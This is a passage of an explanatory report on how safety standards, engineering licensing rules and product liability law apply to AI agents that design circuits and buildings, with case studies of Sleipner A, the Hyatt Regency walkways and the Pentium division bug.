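| ISO 26262, if the circuit were in a car at ASIL D | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3: qualification |
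| DO-254, if it were in an aircraft at level A | No further evidence about the tool | Qualification as a design tool |

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 assigns class T3 in both columns because the class depends only on what happens to the tool's output. It also defines the classes in terms of executable code, and a circuit description is not, strictly speaking, executable code. According to IEC (2026), Part 2 of the next edition, which covers hardware, adds a reference to the rules for support tools.

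At TUS 1, the draft highly recommends only user documentation and a plan for using the tool that includes the tool's classification. At TUS 3, it also highly recommends an assessment of the tool in its working environment, control over its configuration, a process for handling reported problems, and evidence that its developers worked from a specification and verified the result. TUS 4 adds the tool's architecture and module tests with measured code coverage.

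The project with independent verification also has to classify its checkers. Its simulator is a TIC2 tool, which at SIL 3 needs TUS 1 or 2. Qualifying the simulator is usually worthwhile, since a company can use it on many designs. To reduce the cost of qualification, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, proposed analyzing a whole chain of tools at once, with a model of each tool's possible errors and the measures against them.

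The lighter classification requires independent verification. If the agent wrote both the design and the tests, one misreading could put the same mistake in both. A TD1 claim would then need an outside reference, such as the validated software that Design Conductor's agents used for some of their blocks.

The detection grades also don't account for how often the tool is wrong. In the earlier example, an agent that got half of its attempts wrong had errors in 2% of its accepted designs after a check that catches 98% of errors. With the same check, a mature compiler that gets one output in 10,000 wrong would have errors in about two in a million. Both tools could receive TD1, although the agent's accepted work is about 10,000 times more likely to be wrong. An assessor could reasonably demand a stronger check for the agent, but ISO 26262 doesn't put a number on "high confidence".

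Two definitions in the draft of Part 4 (IEC, 2025) could also affect the classification. Verification of a tool's output is direct if it depends on no other software tool, and indirect otherwise. An engineer who reads the circuit description line by line therefore verifies it directly, while a simulation or formal proof of the same description is indirect verification. If the final text gives TD1 only for direct verification, the simulated tests on the press would be rated TD2, and the agent would need TUS 2. That would favour a human reader over a proof checker even for properties that the proof checker examines far more thoroughly. If the grade depends only on where the errors show up, as in EL-Sayed's slides, the tests could still be rated TD1.

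### Why a changing model is hard to qualify

A project that can't independently verify the agent's output has to qualify the agent. The project could try several kinds of evidence, but none suits a large language model well.

A team can produce evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification only if the tool has one. A compiler does, because the definition of the programming language states what each program must do. Nobody can write a comparable document for a model that accepts any request in English. A team can specify a narrow task and test the agent on it, but the number of tests then limits the strength of the evidence, as it does for any design.

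Evidence about development is also a problem. The software around the model runs the tools and handles files, and engineers can specify and test its modules. The model itself is a huge set of numbers adjusted by training, with no modules written to meet a requirement, so engineers cannot produce the TUS 4 evidence on architecture and module tests for it.

In EL-Sayed's example of a SIL 2 product, the evidence for the compiler is that it is highly regarded in the industry and that the developers used it on many earlier projects. A record of successful use helps only while the tool stays the same. According to EL-Sayed, the 2010 edition requires that each new version of a tool be qualified and that the project's configuration records include information about T2 and T3 tools. Suppliers replace language models often, and a hosted model can change without its customers installing anything. A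 company that wants a usable record has to keep using one version while better ones appear.

Even deterministic tools are hard to qualify if they change quickly. LLVM (2025), the open-source project behind many compilers, describes its software as large, evolving and highly configurable, and says it lacks structured evidence of quality. Many vendors have privately qualified their own LLVM-based compilers, which duplicates the work.

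An AI model can produce a different circuit each time it gets the same request, partly because the software usually picks each word at random from the model's likely candidates. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, an article by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, lists 16 properties that software should have if its developers follow IEC 61508, including predictability, repeatability and a defined configuration. It leaves open whether evidence for such properties will still be possible when AI generates the software. A team can remove much of the randomness by fixing the model version and the random choices, but the agent will then repeat its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and a small change in the wording of the request can still lead to a different circuit.

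The agent's randomness matters much less if the team verifies the output, because the team keeps and tests the one circuit description that the agent produced. Human engineers aren't expected to write the same circuit twice either. The team still needs a record of where that description came from. LHP, an engineering consultancy that applies ISO 26262, treats the whole AI workflow as a tool under clause 11. It would reject work from an undated AI session with no record of the prompt or the model, even if the work is correct.

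### Slotosch's toolchain of AI tools

Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, applies the same principle to a whole development process. In his proposed ISO 26262 toolchain, AI tools design the architecture of automotive software, write the code and test cases, and carry out reviews. He classifies each AI tool and follows it with traditional checks, such as static analysis and code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. The process would then need only a minimal number of human interventions.

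Slotosch describes the concept as primarily theoretical, with no practical experience of implementing it. He also co-founded Validas, so he has a commercial interest in companies qualifying AI tools. The proposal is still useful because it shows how far a company could take the rules. The company would not need to qualify a language model at a high confidence level if older, deterministic tools caught the model's errors.

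Whether later checks would catch an AI tool's error depends on the kind of error. Static analysis is good at finding code that divides by zero or reads memory it should not, but it can't find a wrong number that came from a misread requirement. Suppose a controller must cut the power at 80 degrees and the AI tools have put 90 into both the code and the test. The test passes, the analyser finds nothing wrong, and coverage can reach 100%, because it measures which lines the tests ran, not whether the expected results were right. An AI reviewer might notice the discrepancy if it works from the original requirement. A strict assessor would probably accept TD1 for coding errors in this toolchain but not for misread requirements, so the few human interventions would have to focus on how the requirements were understood.

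*Culture Clashes*, a 2026 paper published by the engineering society SAE, sorts the uses of language models in safety engineering by how autonomous the model is, how much its output affects the product, and how easily people can observe that output. The paper adds that engineers may rely on the models too much or reject them without good reason, a risk that the tool classes don't cover.

### Who has to do the reviewing

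The standards also set rules for the people who assess a project. Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1 calls for functional safety assessments, in which someone outside the work confirms that the project followed the required process and that the results suit the claimed SIL. Intertek, which performs such assessments, says in *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) that many engineers mistake this for a final audit, whereas the standard expects several assessments during a project.

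The assessor must be more independent at higher SILs. In the 2010 edition, an independent person is enough at SIL 1. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where there are two options, the standard recommends the more independent one if the team has little experience with similar designs or the technology is new, as would be the case in many projects that use AI agents today.

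According to Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a unit inside the company can qualify as an independent organisation if it has management and resources separate from the developers' and the skills to assess safety systems. A small company may have to hire outsiders even for the lower levels of independence.

ISO 26262 has similar rules for confirmation measures, which are reviews of key documents, an audit of the process and an assessment of the achieved safety. The required independence runs from I0 to I3. At I1 someone other than the author must carry out the measure, at I2 someone from a different team, and at I3 someone whose department or organisation is independent of the author in management, resources and release authority. The functional safety assessment requires I3 at ASIL D.

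The wording of these rules suggests that the independent party is meant to be a human rather than an AI system. IEC 61508 refers to an independent person, and ISO 26262 to a different person. According to IEC (2026), the definitions in the third edition of IEC 61508 include "levels of independence of persons", and Part 1 will contain more detailed requirements on "competence of people". The introduction to IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 includes humans in the management of verification and decision making. Where the independent party is a department or an organisation, the rules assume that people staff it. A company that named a second AI agent as its assessor would have to argue against the plain meaning of the text.

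The standard does not require a person to read the design, however. At SIL 3, the assessor of the press might study the safety plan, the classification of the agent and the test reports without opening the circuit description. A project can satisfy the standard this way if the evidence is good enough. Fully autonomous design is hard to reconcile with the rules on assessment, but they allow automated design if a person then judges the evidence. Whether the law also requires a licensed engineer is a separate matter.

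The 2010 tables on independence concern assessment. The third edition's new Annex B also sets minimum levels of independence for verification and validation, so the engineers who test the press would have to meet them.

These standards define independence by reporting lines, budgets and responsibility. Intertek says the purpose is to protect against "self-confirmation bias" as well as technical error. The rules guard against a manager who wants to ship on time, or an engineer who trusts their own work too much. They do not measure whether two reviewers are likely to make the same mistake. Two human engineers from different companies probably differ in training and experience. But two agents built on the same model could work in separate departments, under separate managers, and still misread a sentence the same way, as the two agents that translated the arbiter's specification did. A rule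 for AI reviewers would have to cover the underlying models as well as the reporting lines.

### The new texts on AI

Neither of the documents that should settle some of these questions is complete. One is the third edition of IEC 61508, which standards catalogues listed for publication in September 2026. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June, and voting on Parts 1 to 4 closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), but in early December the parts were still listed as "in development". The 61508 Association, a UK industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then the 2010 edition applies.

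The third edition of IEC 61508 will have a full annex on confidence in tools (Annex H of Part 3) but few rules specific to AI. The 2025 draft of Part 3 only refers to outside guidance on AI. The draft of Part 1 sorts software into technology classes by how far the existing rules can handle it. Class I falls under IEC 61508 as it stands, while class II must also meet ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI and functional safety. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy article, calls this caution understandable because the subject is far from mature.

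ISO/IEC TS 22440 is further behind. Its predecessor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, which sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions. The new specification keeps this scope and adds verification to the design work, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

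A company that uses an AI agent to design a safety circuit in December 2026 has to apply rules written for compilers and test tools. In practice, the easiest way to comply is to verify the circuit independently and have a competent person assess the evidence.

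## Licensed engineers, signatures and liability

In the United States, a company can meet the functional safety standards without employing a licensed engineer, but it usually needs one to put up an office building. Each state licenses professional engineers, and the engineer responsible for a building's structure personally signs and seals the drawings. Licensing rules limit which drawings an engineer may seal, and most of these rules were written before anyone could ask an AI agent for a complete design.

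### Responsible charge

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, publishes the *Model Law* (2023), a template for state laws. The template allows engineers to seal only work that they prepared or had in their responsible charge, which it defines as "direct control and personal supervision". A board can fine an engineer who breaks this rule or take away their licence. Unlicensed subordinates may work on a design, but a licensed engineer must direct and verify their work and make the final design decisions.

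Some states specify what direct control means. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the engineer to have and use the authority to change or reject both the work in progress and the final product, continuously as the work develops. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design. Maryland's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, refers to supervision that requires "initiative, professional skill, and independent judgment".

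The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, gives the most explicit definition. It defines the engineer in responsible charge as someone who takes an active part from conception to completion, which excludes anyone who only reviews the drawings afterwards.

One reason is that finished drawings show what the designer decided but not what the designer failed to ask. In the case of the office floor whose tenant fills it with paper archives, an engineer who directs the design talks to the owner when choosing the loads and may hear about the archives. An engineer who receives the finished drawings sees 50 pounds per square foot, the right value for an office, and finds nothing to correct.

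### What the licensing bodies say about AI

NCEES's position statement on AI, number 6.10, adopted in 2025, describes AI as a tool that assists professional judgment but doesn't replace it. Under the statement, engineers must oversee and validate all critical processes, check AI results independently before using them, and not use AI to work outside their own competence. The statement also calls for state boards to write their own rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the text to its licensees on 23 January 2026, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and told them that it was not part of Idaho law or rule. NCEES's template law hasn't changed either. *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (NCEES, 2026) includes 13 amendments from the committee that maintains the template law and rules,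 and none concerns AI.

North Carolina's state board goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which tell engineers to supervise the work in progress, keep records of the AI's inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without AI.

For a single beam this is easy. The office beam in the earlier load example carries 750 pounds of live load per foot over 37.5 feet. If it rests on a support at each end, that load produces a bending moment at mid-span of 750 × 37.5² / 8, or about 132,000 pound-feet, which an engineer can work out on paper. For a whole frame, the engineer could rerun the analysis in conventional software, since the guideline rules out only AI programs. But if the agent compared 10,000 layouts before choosing one, the engineer could confirm that the chosen frame is strong enough but probably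 couldn't repeat the search. The rule is practical if the board only expects engineers to be able to confirm the result. If it expects them to be able to arrive at the same design, they can use AI only for work they could have done themselves.

Other bodies ask mainly for a good review. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI like any other software tool, which engineers may use as long as they oversee and review the results. In July 2026, the AI working group of Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, issued *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*. In it, Cortis, Edman and colleagues write that the authority to sign off is personal and that engineers can't delegate it to a tool. They recommend stricter controls as the risk rises. Using AI to improve the wording of a text requires only a basic review, while using it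 in ways that influence design decisions or sign-off requires formal verification and validation, traceable sources and an independent review. The note does not require engineers to have directed the work from the start. They may approve work that they understand and can justify, and should treat AI output like any other outside contribution.

### An ethics case

NSPE's ethics board, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, considered the case of an environmental engineer who used AI tools to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to draw up plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory look. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required. The board concluded that using the drafting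 tool was acceptable in itself, but that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans before sealing them.

The board was more lenient about the report. It criticised the engineer for uploading the client's information without permission and for leaving out citations, but it accepted that the thorough check had kept the report under the engineer's direction and control. This is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition, under which reviewing a finished document does not give an engineer responsible charge. The engineer had monitored the site for more than a year and had refined the AI's draft with further prompts, which may explain the board's leniency. Still, the case leaves some doubt about how far a very thorough check can make up for not having directed the work.

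The board also compared AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor sets the constraints, questions the proposals and accepts a solution only after understanding it. The National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) makes the same comparison for AI errors. The comparison fits less well when an agent hands over a whole building design at once, because an intern usually hands over one piece at a time and the supervisor sees the work develop.

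### A building that an agent designed

Suppose an owner asks an AI agent for a four-storey office building. The agent chooses the frame, takes the live loads from the published table, sizes the members and produces the drawings in an afternoon. An engineer who had no part in the design then seals the drawings. The table shows where that engineer stands under each text after a quick look and after a full recalculation, and where an engineer who directed the agent would stand. It applies the texts as worded, and a board could read some of them differently.

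| Text | Quick look at the finished drawings | Full recalculation of the finished design | Engineer sets the loads and framing and approves each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES template, section 150.10 A.10 | Breach | Probably a breach | Complies |
| Nebraska Administrative Code | Breach | Breach: nobody supervised the work in progress | Complies |
| Alabama Administrative Code | Breach | Unclear: did the engineer make the technical decisions? | Complies |
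| North Carolina's AI guidelines | Falls short | Falls short: nobody supervised the work in progress | Complies if the engineer keeps records and can reproduce the result |
| NCEES statement 6.10 (not law) | Falls short | Unclear | Complies if the engineer also checks the results independently |
| Engineers Europe's advice (not law) | Falls short | Complies if someone independent also reviews it | Complies if someone independent also reviews it |

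Under section 170.10 of the template, public bodies, such as a town commissioning a school, also may not practise engineering unless a professional engineer has responsible charge of the project.

The clause on subordinates fits an agent less well because it covers a licensed engineer's employees and subordinates, and software is probably neither. Even if a board treated the agent as an intern, the agent would have exceeded that role by making the final design decisions. North Carolina's rule on responsible charge, by contrast, can apply to an agent's design as easily as to a person's. According to the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024), the updated rule no longer contains the word "employee" and requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it.

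The full recalculation is the hardest case. Boards wrote these rules for designs that took weeks or months, so there was always work in progress to supervise. With a fast agent, the engineer could treat the first complete design as a draft, question the loads and the framing, and send it back with changes. This would arguably count as supervising work in progress, with a human in the loop. A board would probably want evidence that the engineer changed or rejected things, since Nebraska's rule requires engineers both to have authority and to use it. Every text in the table rules out fully autonomous design.

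### Why a circuit board needs no seal

Most practising engineers in the US have no licence, according to the trade magazine Design World. They don't need one because of the industrial exemption. In Florida, according to Bracken, a former chair of the state's engineering board, a corporation's full-time employees may design its manufactured products without a licence, provided the corporation is not in the business of engineering as such. Florida has similar exemptions for utilities and for defence, space and aerospace companies. NSPE counts licensing exemptions of some kind in 53 US states and territories.

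The exemption dates from around 1940, when industrial firms and utilities were resisting the spread of licensing laws. They argued that the public did not need licensing as long as a firm took responsibility for its engineers' work and was liable for their negligence. In Bracken's account, licensing therefore protects people who buy engineering services, while safety standards and product liability protect people who use products.

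Two designs can therefore fall under different rules even if a failure in either could kill the same worker. A manufacturer could let an agent design the safety circuit of a press, test it in simulation and have an assessor study the evidence, and US licensing law would not require an engineer's seal. If the same agent designed the steel roof over the press, a licensed engineer would have to direct the work. The licensing rules do not depend on how good the automatic checks are, although those checks may be much better for the circuit than for the roof.

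Bracken warns that the exemption does not allow a company to broker engineering services. A manufacturer that runs a board-design agent for its own products is probably exempt, but a start-up that uses the same agent to design safety-relevant boards for paying customers may not be.

NSPE wants to abolish the licensure exemptions. Its *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) argues that the public is safer when someone in the decision chain has a duty to safety that overrides everything else. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, supported the industrial exemption but offered to reconsider if state boards made it easier for engineers to use a licence from one state in another.

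Regulators can also require an engineer's signature for a single step. NSPE reports that after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil well blowout, the US offshore safety agency issued rules requiring a licensed engineer to review and certify certain changes to a well's casing and cementing. A similar rule for AI-designed products could cover only the decisions that automatic checks handle badly.

### Who pays when the design fails

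If a building fails in the US, the people it injures can bring claims against the engineer who sealed the design and the engineer's firm. Under the NCEES template, neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other. The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a trade body for engineering companies, based *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) on 21 interviews with firms, clients, insurers, lawyers and others. The legal and insurance specialists said that liability comes from failing to take reasonable professional care with AI output, not from the AI itself. These are opinions, and litigation over AI-assisted engineering is only beginning. A few interviewees said that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use AI to check their work.

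A standard of reasonable care doesn't guarantee that victims are compensated. An engineer who directed the agent and checked its work as well as a competent colleague would have done may owe nothing, even if the building fails. The defence would be much weaker if the engineer had sealed the drawings after a quick look.

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date given in a correction published in May. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the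 defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

A company that has someone else design its product still counts as the manufacturer, so it can't avoid liability by leaving the design to an AI system. Having a person review the design doesn't remove its liability either. The company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that will rarely be true of a mistake that a competent reviewer would have noticed. Review still helps the manufacturer by preventing some of the failures it would have to pay for.

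The tool vendor can be liable too. The directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive also covers digital manufacturing files, which contain what a machine needs to make an object. A vendor that sells a machine-ready file for a bracket can therefore be liable in much the same way as a company that sells the bracket.

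A building is not a product under the directive because it isn't movable, but its beams and the software that designed it are products. Someone hurt in a collapse could sue the software vendor, though it might be difficult to prove the software defective. The vendor could reply that its instructions told engineers to check every result. If the court still found the software defective, the vendor could not reduce the compensation by arguing that the engineer who sealed the drawings should have caught the error.

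The directive gives rights only to natural persons, and it excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A chip company that has to pay for a new mask set because of an AI tool's error must rely on its contract with the vendor.

US licensing rules apply to vendors mainly if they sell engineering services. Under the NCEES template, a firm that offers engineering services needs a certificate from the licensing board and a licensed engineer to manage the work. A vendor that sells finished building designs to owners probably falls under this rule, while one that sells software to engineers probably doesn't. NSPE wants people who develop AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers, but this is only a proposal.

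### Whether the signature protects anyone

The first argument for the signature rule is that a licensed engineer can lose the right to practise, and so has a personal reason to refuse to seal a bad design, even if the employer or client is in a hurry. Responsible charge also involves an engineer when the owner explains the building's use and someone chooses the loads, which is where automatic checks are weakest. And it limits how many designs one engineer can seal, because nobody can direct and understand a hundred frames a week.

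Critics can point out that a seal doesn't make anyone better at finding errors. An engineer who has 12 minutes to review a set of drawings will miss about as much with a licence at stake as without one. Bracken, himself a licensed engineer, warns that a licence does not guarantee competent work. Engineers also break the rule against sealing work they did not supervise. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Texas* lists this among the most common violations in the Texas board's 2024–25 cases, though it is a course vendor's summary and so a weak source. If AI vendors paid engineers to seal designs in bulk, the signature would mostly serve to assign blame.

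The critics are right about the seal on its own, because most of the protection comes from the engineer's duty to direct the work. A board that accepted a quick review of finished drawings would lose that protection, though it would still have someone to blame. How much protection the duty provides is unknown. NSPE's case against the exemptions rests on the engineer's duty to the public and includes no accident figures. A fair comparison of buildings and manufactured products would also be difficult, because they fail in different ways and go through different checks.

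## Design errors that reached the factory or the field

Most of what engineers know about design errors that escape review comes from projects in which people did both the designing and the reviewing. Surveys of ordinary projects and official inquiries into a few major failures show how well that approach works, and so what an automated process would have to match.

### How many chips work the first time

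Siemens EDA, a maker of chip design software, has surveyed chip projects with Wilson Research Group since 2007. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* covers 604 participants, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. Only 5% of the custom chip participants reported first-silicon success, meaning the first version from the factory was fit for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. In *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, Flaherty quotes a Siemens executive who gives 24% for 2022 and 32% for 2020.

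In a survey reported by Siemens EDA, participants working on custom chips spent an average of 49% of project time on functional verification. Among the FPGA participants who answered the question, 98% reported that at least one non-trivial bug had escaped into production.

The worked example in the review-cost model assumed that 1% of designs still contain a serious error after the automatic checks. The survey suggests a far higher share for large chips, even after engineers have also reviewed them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a large chip has many separate places for an error and some respins may follow a change in customer requirements, but a team that applies the formula to a processor should probably start with an error rate well above 1%.

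In the blog post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief scientist for verification, writes that logic and functional errors remain a major contributor to respins, but that participants also reported problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Foster thinks the chips themselves have changed, since almost all of them now contain processors and depend on software. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how such a chip can fail even though every block is correct, the formal proofs pass and the software boots in emulation. Different teams check different assumptions, and some assumptions stay unwritten until the first chips arrive and the parts run together under real conditions.

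It is more certain that the figures are low than that they fell. Until 2022 the survey recruited from industry lists, including the membership of Siemens' own training site. From 2024 it used a sample provider that screened people for relevant experience, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), which advises caution with exact comparisons across the change. Part of the drop from 24% to 14% may therefore reflect different respondents. The drop from 14.4% to 5% would be more certain if both surveys recruited in the same way, but Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from purchased industry lists, which is hard to reconcile with the later account. Some questions in 2024 also had many missing answers.

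The mix of projects also affects the success rate, which can fall because newcomers join an industry, even if no established team gets worse. An especially large number of the 2026 participants worked on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right, and participation from such projects had grown. The 2024 decline was sharpest among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that had begun to design their own chips, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

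Siemens also has a commercial interest in the result. It wrote the questions and analysed the answers for the 2024 survey, although it left its account team's customer list out of the sample to limit bias. In Flaherty's article, the executive moves directly from alarm about the 14% figure to the company's new AI verification tools. But even the best recent figure, 32% in 2020, means that about two out of three first versions were not ready for production, and any bias would have to be very large to change that.

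### Whether AI made things better or worse

The 2026 survey was the first in the series to report on AI. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants use AI or machine learning beyond evaluation and pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across the verification flow. They mostly use it to find the causes of bugs, write tests, and measure how much of the design the tests have covered. They most often report higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits. The main obstacles, which do not include cost, are connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and difficulty trusting results that are hard to explain.

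Set beside the 5%, these numbers don't show whether AI lowered the success rate or kept it from falling further. This is partly because the survey counted older machine learning and optimisation methods as AI, along with language models. A team that has used statistics to tune its test selection for ten years therefore counts as a user, as does a team whose agent writes circuits. The survey series also has no earlier AI figure for comparison, and the success rate was already falling between 2020 and 2022, before language models could do much of this work.

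Comparing AI users with non-users in 2026 doesn't help much either. If the chip participants resemble the whole sample, about 55 of the 320 have not gone beyond pilots. At a 5% success rate, about three of those 55 would have had a working first chip. Five or six successes would double the rate, but a difference of two or three people could easily be chance. Siemens treats comparisons between subgroups as only directional. Teams with the most difficult chips also probably have the most reason to try AI, so a lower success rate among users could reflect harder projects.

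A useful study would compare similar chips designed with and without AI agents and count the errors found after tape-out in each group. The survey instead covered projects that people still ran, with engineers using AI for particular tasks, so it contains no evidence on fully autonomous design.

Surveys also reveal little about why a particular error got past review. Inquiries into single failures are much better for this, because investigators with access to drawings, test records and witnesses can reconstruct who checked what.

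### Sleipner A: the engineers checked where the software told them to

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the Norwegian North Sea. Its hollow concrete base was 110 metres high and built as a cluster of 24 cells. On 23 August 1991 the builders were lowering the base into a fjord, to prepare for floating the deck over it, when a wall failed and water rushed in. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. Everyone on board escaped unhurt. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the value of the structure at 180 million dollars and the total loss at about 700 million.

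Statoil, which operated the field, investigated the loss of the Sleipner structure, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) summarises its findings. The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces, 23,000 in this case, and calculates the forces on each. In the area that failed, the model gave shear forces, which push one part of a wall sideways past the next, at only 53% of their correct value. The real force was therefore about 1.9 times the calculated one, more than the usual safety factor of 1.5 can cover.

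The designers also overestimated the strength of the wall. It had to withstand the pressure of 70 metres of water, or 105 metres with the safety factor. The formulas in the 1977 Norwegian concrete code predicted that it would hold until 120 metres, but it failed at about 65. A program that applied the code perfectly would probably have accepted this wall. Statoil's team similarly concluded that even correct forces would not have produced a correct design, because the joint where the walls met needed a separate detailed analysis, which was never done. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) also attributes the accident to two simultaneous errors, one in the force analysis and one in the layout of the steel reinforcement.

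The software checked several thousand places in the structure under several hundred load combinations and selected the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because it had underestimated the force and overestimated the strength at the ends of these walls, those places were missing from the list the engineers worked from.

Statoil said that internal controls at the contractor and a subcontractor should have caught the errors, and that there had been few independent evaluations of the computer results. Collins and colleagues add that the project's quality assurance was expensive and very formal. They recommend estimating the main forces by simple hand calculation, which they say is possible for any structure, however complex. The contractor designed the replacement base by hand, with methods from the slide-rule era, because correcting the software would have taken too long and the delayed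 gas field was losing perhaps a million dollars a day. The new base was ready for sea in 1993.

Software that Collins and colleagues had developed at the University of Toronto predicted failure at 62 metres on its first run. They knew which wall had failed, and the firm responsible for the design had hired them, so this is not a fair test of what an outside checker would have found in advance. But it does suggest that a program could have provided the second check instead of a person, as long as it used a different method. Another run of the same model would have produced the same 53%.

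### The Hyatt Regency walkways: approval without a calculation

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A federal inquiry, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), traced the collapse to the connections between the upper walkway's beams and the steel rods that held it up.

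In the original drawings, the fourth-floor walkway and the second-floor walkway below it hung from the same continuous rods. The beams of each walkway rested on their own nuts, so the nuts under the upper walkway carried only that walkway. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and the other hanging from the fourth-floor beams. The nuts under those beams then had to carry both walkways, which roughly doubled their load.

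Marshall and colleagues found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the capacity that the building code required. Doubling the load reduced this to about 30%. On the night of the collapse, with an estimated 63 people on the two walkways, the load was about 31% of the required capacity, so the original connection would have held.

The change was simple enough for any structural engineer to check on paper. Nobody did, although many people had an opportunity. The disciplinary case that followed, the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), sets out much of the sequence:

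- The project engineer, Daniel Duncan, testified that he expected the fabricator to design the connection. The fabricator understood from his drawings that he had already designed it.
- A technician at the engineering firm asked him about the change from one rod to two. He replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept."
- An architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said that it was.
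- The firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of connections of this type, but Duncan and the firm's president, Jack Gillum, approved the fabricator's drawings without one.
- Part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, for unrelated reasons. The owner then paid the firm extra to check the design of the whole atrium. The engineers reported that they had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but they had checked only the roof steel.

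Marshall and colleagues add that the drawings showing the change had the stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. Before the change, the city had also reviewed the design of the walkways. The surviving notes from that review deal with fire protection, and the review led to a layer of gypsum board around the steel.

Reviewers thus signed off several times without doing the calculation. The project had nearly everything that licensing rules require, including a named engineer whose seal made him personally responsible. The court upheld the loss of both engineers' licences and rejected their defence that fabricators customarily design such connections. The risk of losing their licences had not led either engineer to do the calculation.

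An automatic check looks most attractive in this case. Software that recalculated every connection whenever a drawing changed would not have relied on a busy engineer's assurance, provided it used the calculation's result directly and not someone's report of it. But the licensing commission classed this as a special connection, for which the standard steel manual did not provide all the necessary information. A program built only on the manual's tables might have had no rule for it, and a person would then have had to notice the gap.

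### The Pentium division bug: too rare for ordinary testing

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, sometimes gave wrong answers when dividing. It calculated a quotient two bits at a time, taking each digit, from −2 to 2, from a table with 2,048 entries. If a digit was slightly too large, a negative digit in the next step would correct it, so the table only had to be accurate within certain limits. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0, an error too large for the later steps to correct.

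The chip reached a faulty entry only after an unlikely run of intermediate results. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's circuitry under a microscope, gives the error rate as about one in 9 billion random divisions. At that rate, a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If all 918,000 tests that Design Conductor ran on its adder had been random, they would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a bug this rare.

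Intel found the Pentium's division bug through testing in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale. The company considered it trivial and quietly corrected later versions. That October a mathematician, Thomas Nicely, noticed that three Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, and the story spread. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy, which made customers angrier. In December it agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of 475 million dollars.

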